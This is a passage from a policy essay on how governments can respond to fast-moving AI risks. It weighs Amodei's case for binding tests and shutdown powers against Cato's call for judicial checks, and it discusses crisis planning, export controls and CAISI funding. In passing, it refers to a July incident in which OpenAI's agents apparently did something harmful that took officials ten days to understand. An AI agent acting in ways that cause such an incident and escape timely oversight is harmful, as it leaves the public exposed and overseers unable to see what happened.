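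Mengesha and colleagues also point out that many existing rules depend on the state being able to use them. A duty to report an incident helps only if whoever receives the report can work out what happened and contain it. They recommend that each government decide in advance which agency would lead in each type of crisis and check which companies and allies it could call on. This would take few resources, and it also applies to Britain, where the government's main risk register lists AI as a long-term trend rather than a source of sudden emergencies.

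### Whether slow legislation is a fault or a safeguard

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that legislatures are too slow for AI. He says that in four years models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a law. He thinks even the first serious policies are at least a year behind. If the relevant ability doubles every four months, a one-year delay leaves lawmakers facing systems eight times as capable as those they planned for, and a two-year delay leaves them facing systems 64 times as capable.

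Amodei admits that some of this lateness was deliberate. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic supported only disclosure rules, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and an early law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real risks. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules. He wants the most capable models to have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do, and the government to be able to block or reverse their release. Self-interest may be part of the reason, as with other developers' requests for regulation, since the rules would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

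He also concedes that governments are often slow for good reasons, because they should not use their "grave powers" hastily. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, develops this objection. Cato fears that a president could use the power to shut down models against companies he dislikes or whose models produce content he wants to censor. It says the White House's use of its own framework for evaluating models shows what happens when officials have too much discretion. It therefore welcomes the likelihood of a veto, and wants any shutdown law to set a clear threshold and require the government to persuade a judge. Cato accepts that these protections would slow the response to an emergency.

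The threshold for intervention is hard to write. An Anthropic draft that Cato discusses defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If officials had to wait for harm on that scale, they could not have acted on the July breach. If they only had to show a risk of it, they would be using the kind of judgment Cato wants to limit. A judge can review such decisions quickly, since courts already approve search warrants within hours. An agency could also be allowed to halt a model for a few days, with a court's approval needed to extend the halt. That would give Amodei most of the speed he wants and Cato most of the protection it wants.

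By the end of 2026 the EU could enforce its AI rules, three US states had passed their own, the US and China were talking, and companies had paused some of their riskiest work. This is more than most observers would have predicted in 2023, and people who are content with present institutions can cite it as evidence that those institutions are adapting without a new federal law. But nearly all of it concerns disclosure and promises. The main exception is the EU's enforcement powers, which took effect more than five years after the Commission's first proposal in April 2021. In that time AI went from a research subject to a cause of international incidents.

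### What is holding governments back

Lack of knowledge explains government inaction in the first ten days after the July attack began, when lawmakers had no way to know what OpenAI's agents had done. But the main facts were public by August, so it doesn't explain inaction in the following months. Governments also lack skilled staff, though this shortage is partly a choice. Congress had a proposal to give CAISI $100 million, which would be a tiny part of the federal budget.

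The United States also lacks legal authority that Congress could create. Export controls show what the American government can do when it wants to. In November, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips by issuing a rule, without waiting for Congress. But even on export controls, the government's determination has varied. According to Lau and colleagues, *The New York Times* reported that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist about a year later, in November 2026, when the case had become a scandal.

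In the United States, the main constraint so far looks like political will, above all the president's. His administration cites competition with China. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said when he took charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Political will is therefore hard to separate from international coordination. The president might be more willing to restrain American companies if he believed China would hold back too, and neither country can yet check what the other is doing. But competition with China doesn't explain why CAISI has been left short of staff, since better testing would also help the government find weaknesses in Chinese models.

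Europe is different because the Commission already has the authority to act. If it learns of a dangerous model and does nothing, the likely reason is that it lacks expertise or fears a quarrel with Washington. Britain has the expertise but would have to ask a company to cooperate.

If governments had more political will, they might quickly find that they lack the skill to act. If the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues is even roughly right, governments cannot improvise most of what they would need, and experienced staff take longer to find than money. Funding for CAISI would help show whether will or skill is the tighter limit, because it requires no new power over companies and has support in both parties. If Congress still doesn't fund the center in 2027, the problem is will, but if it does and the center can't hire enough people who understand the models, skill has become the tighter limit.
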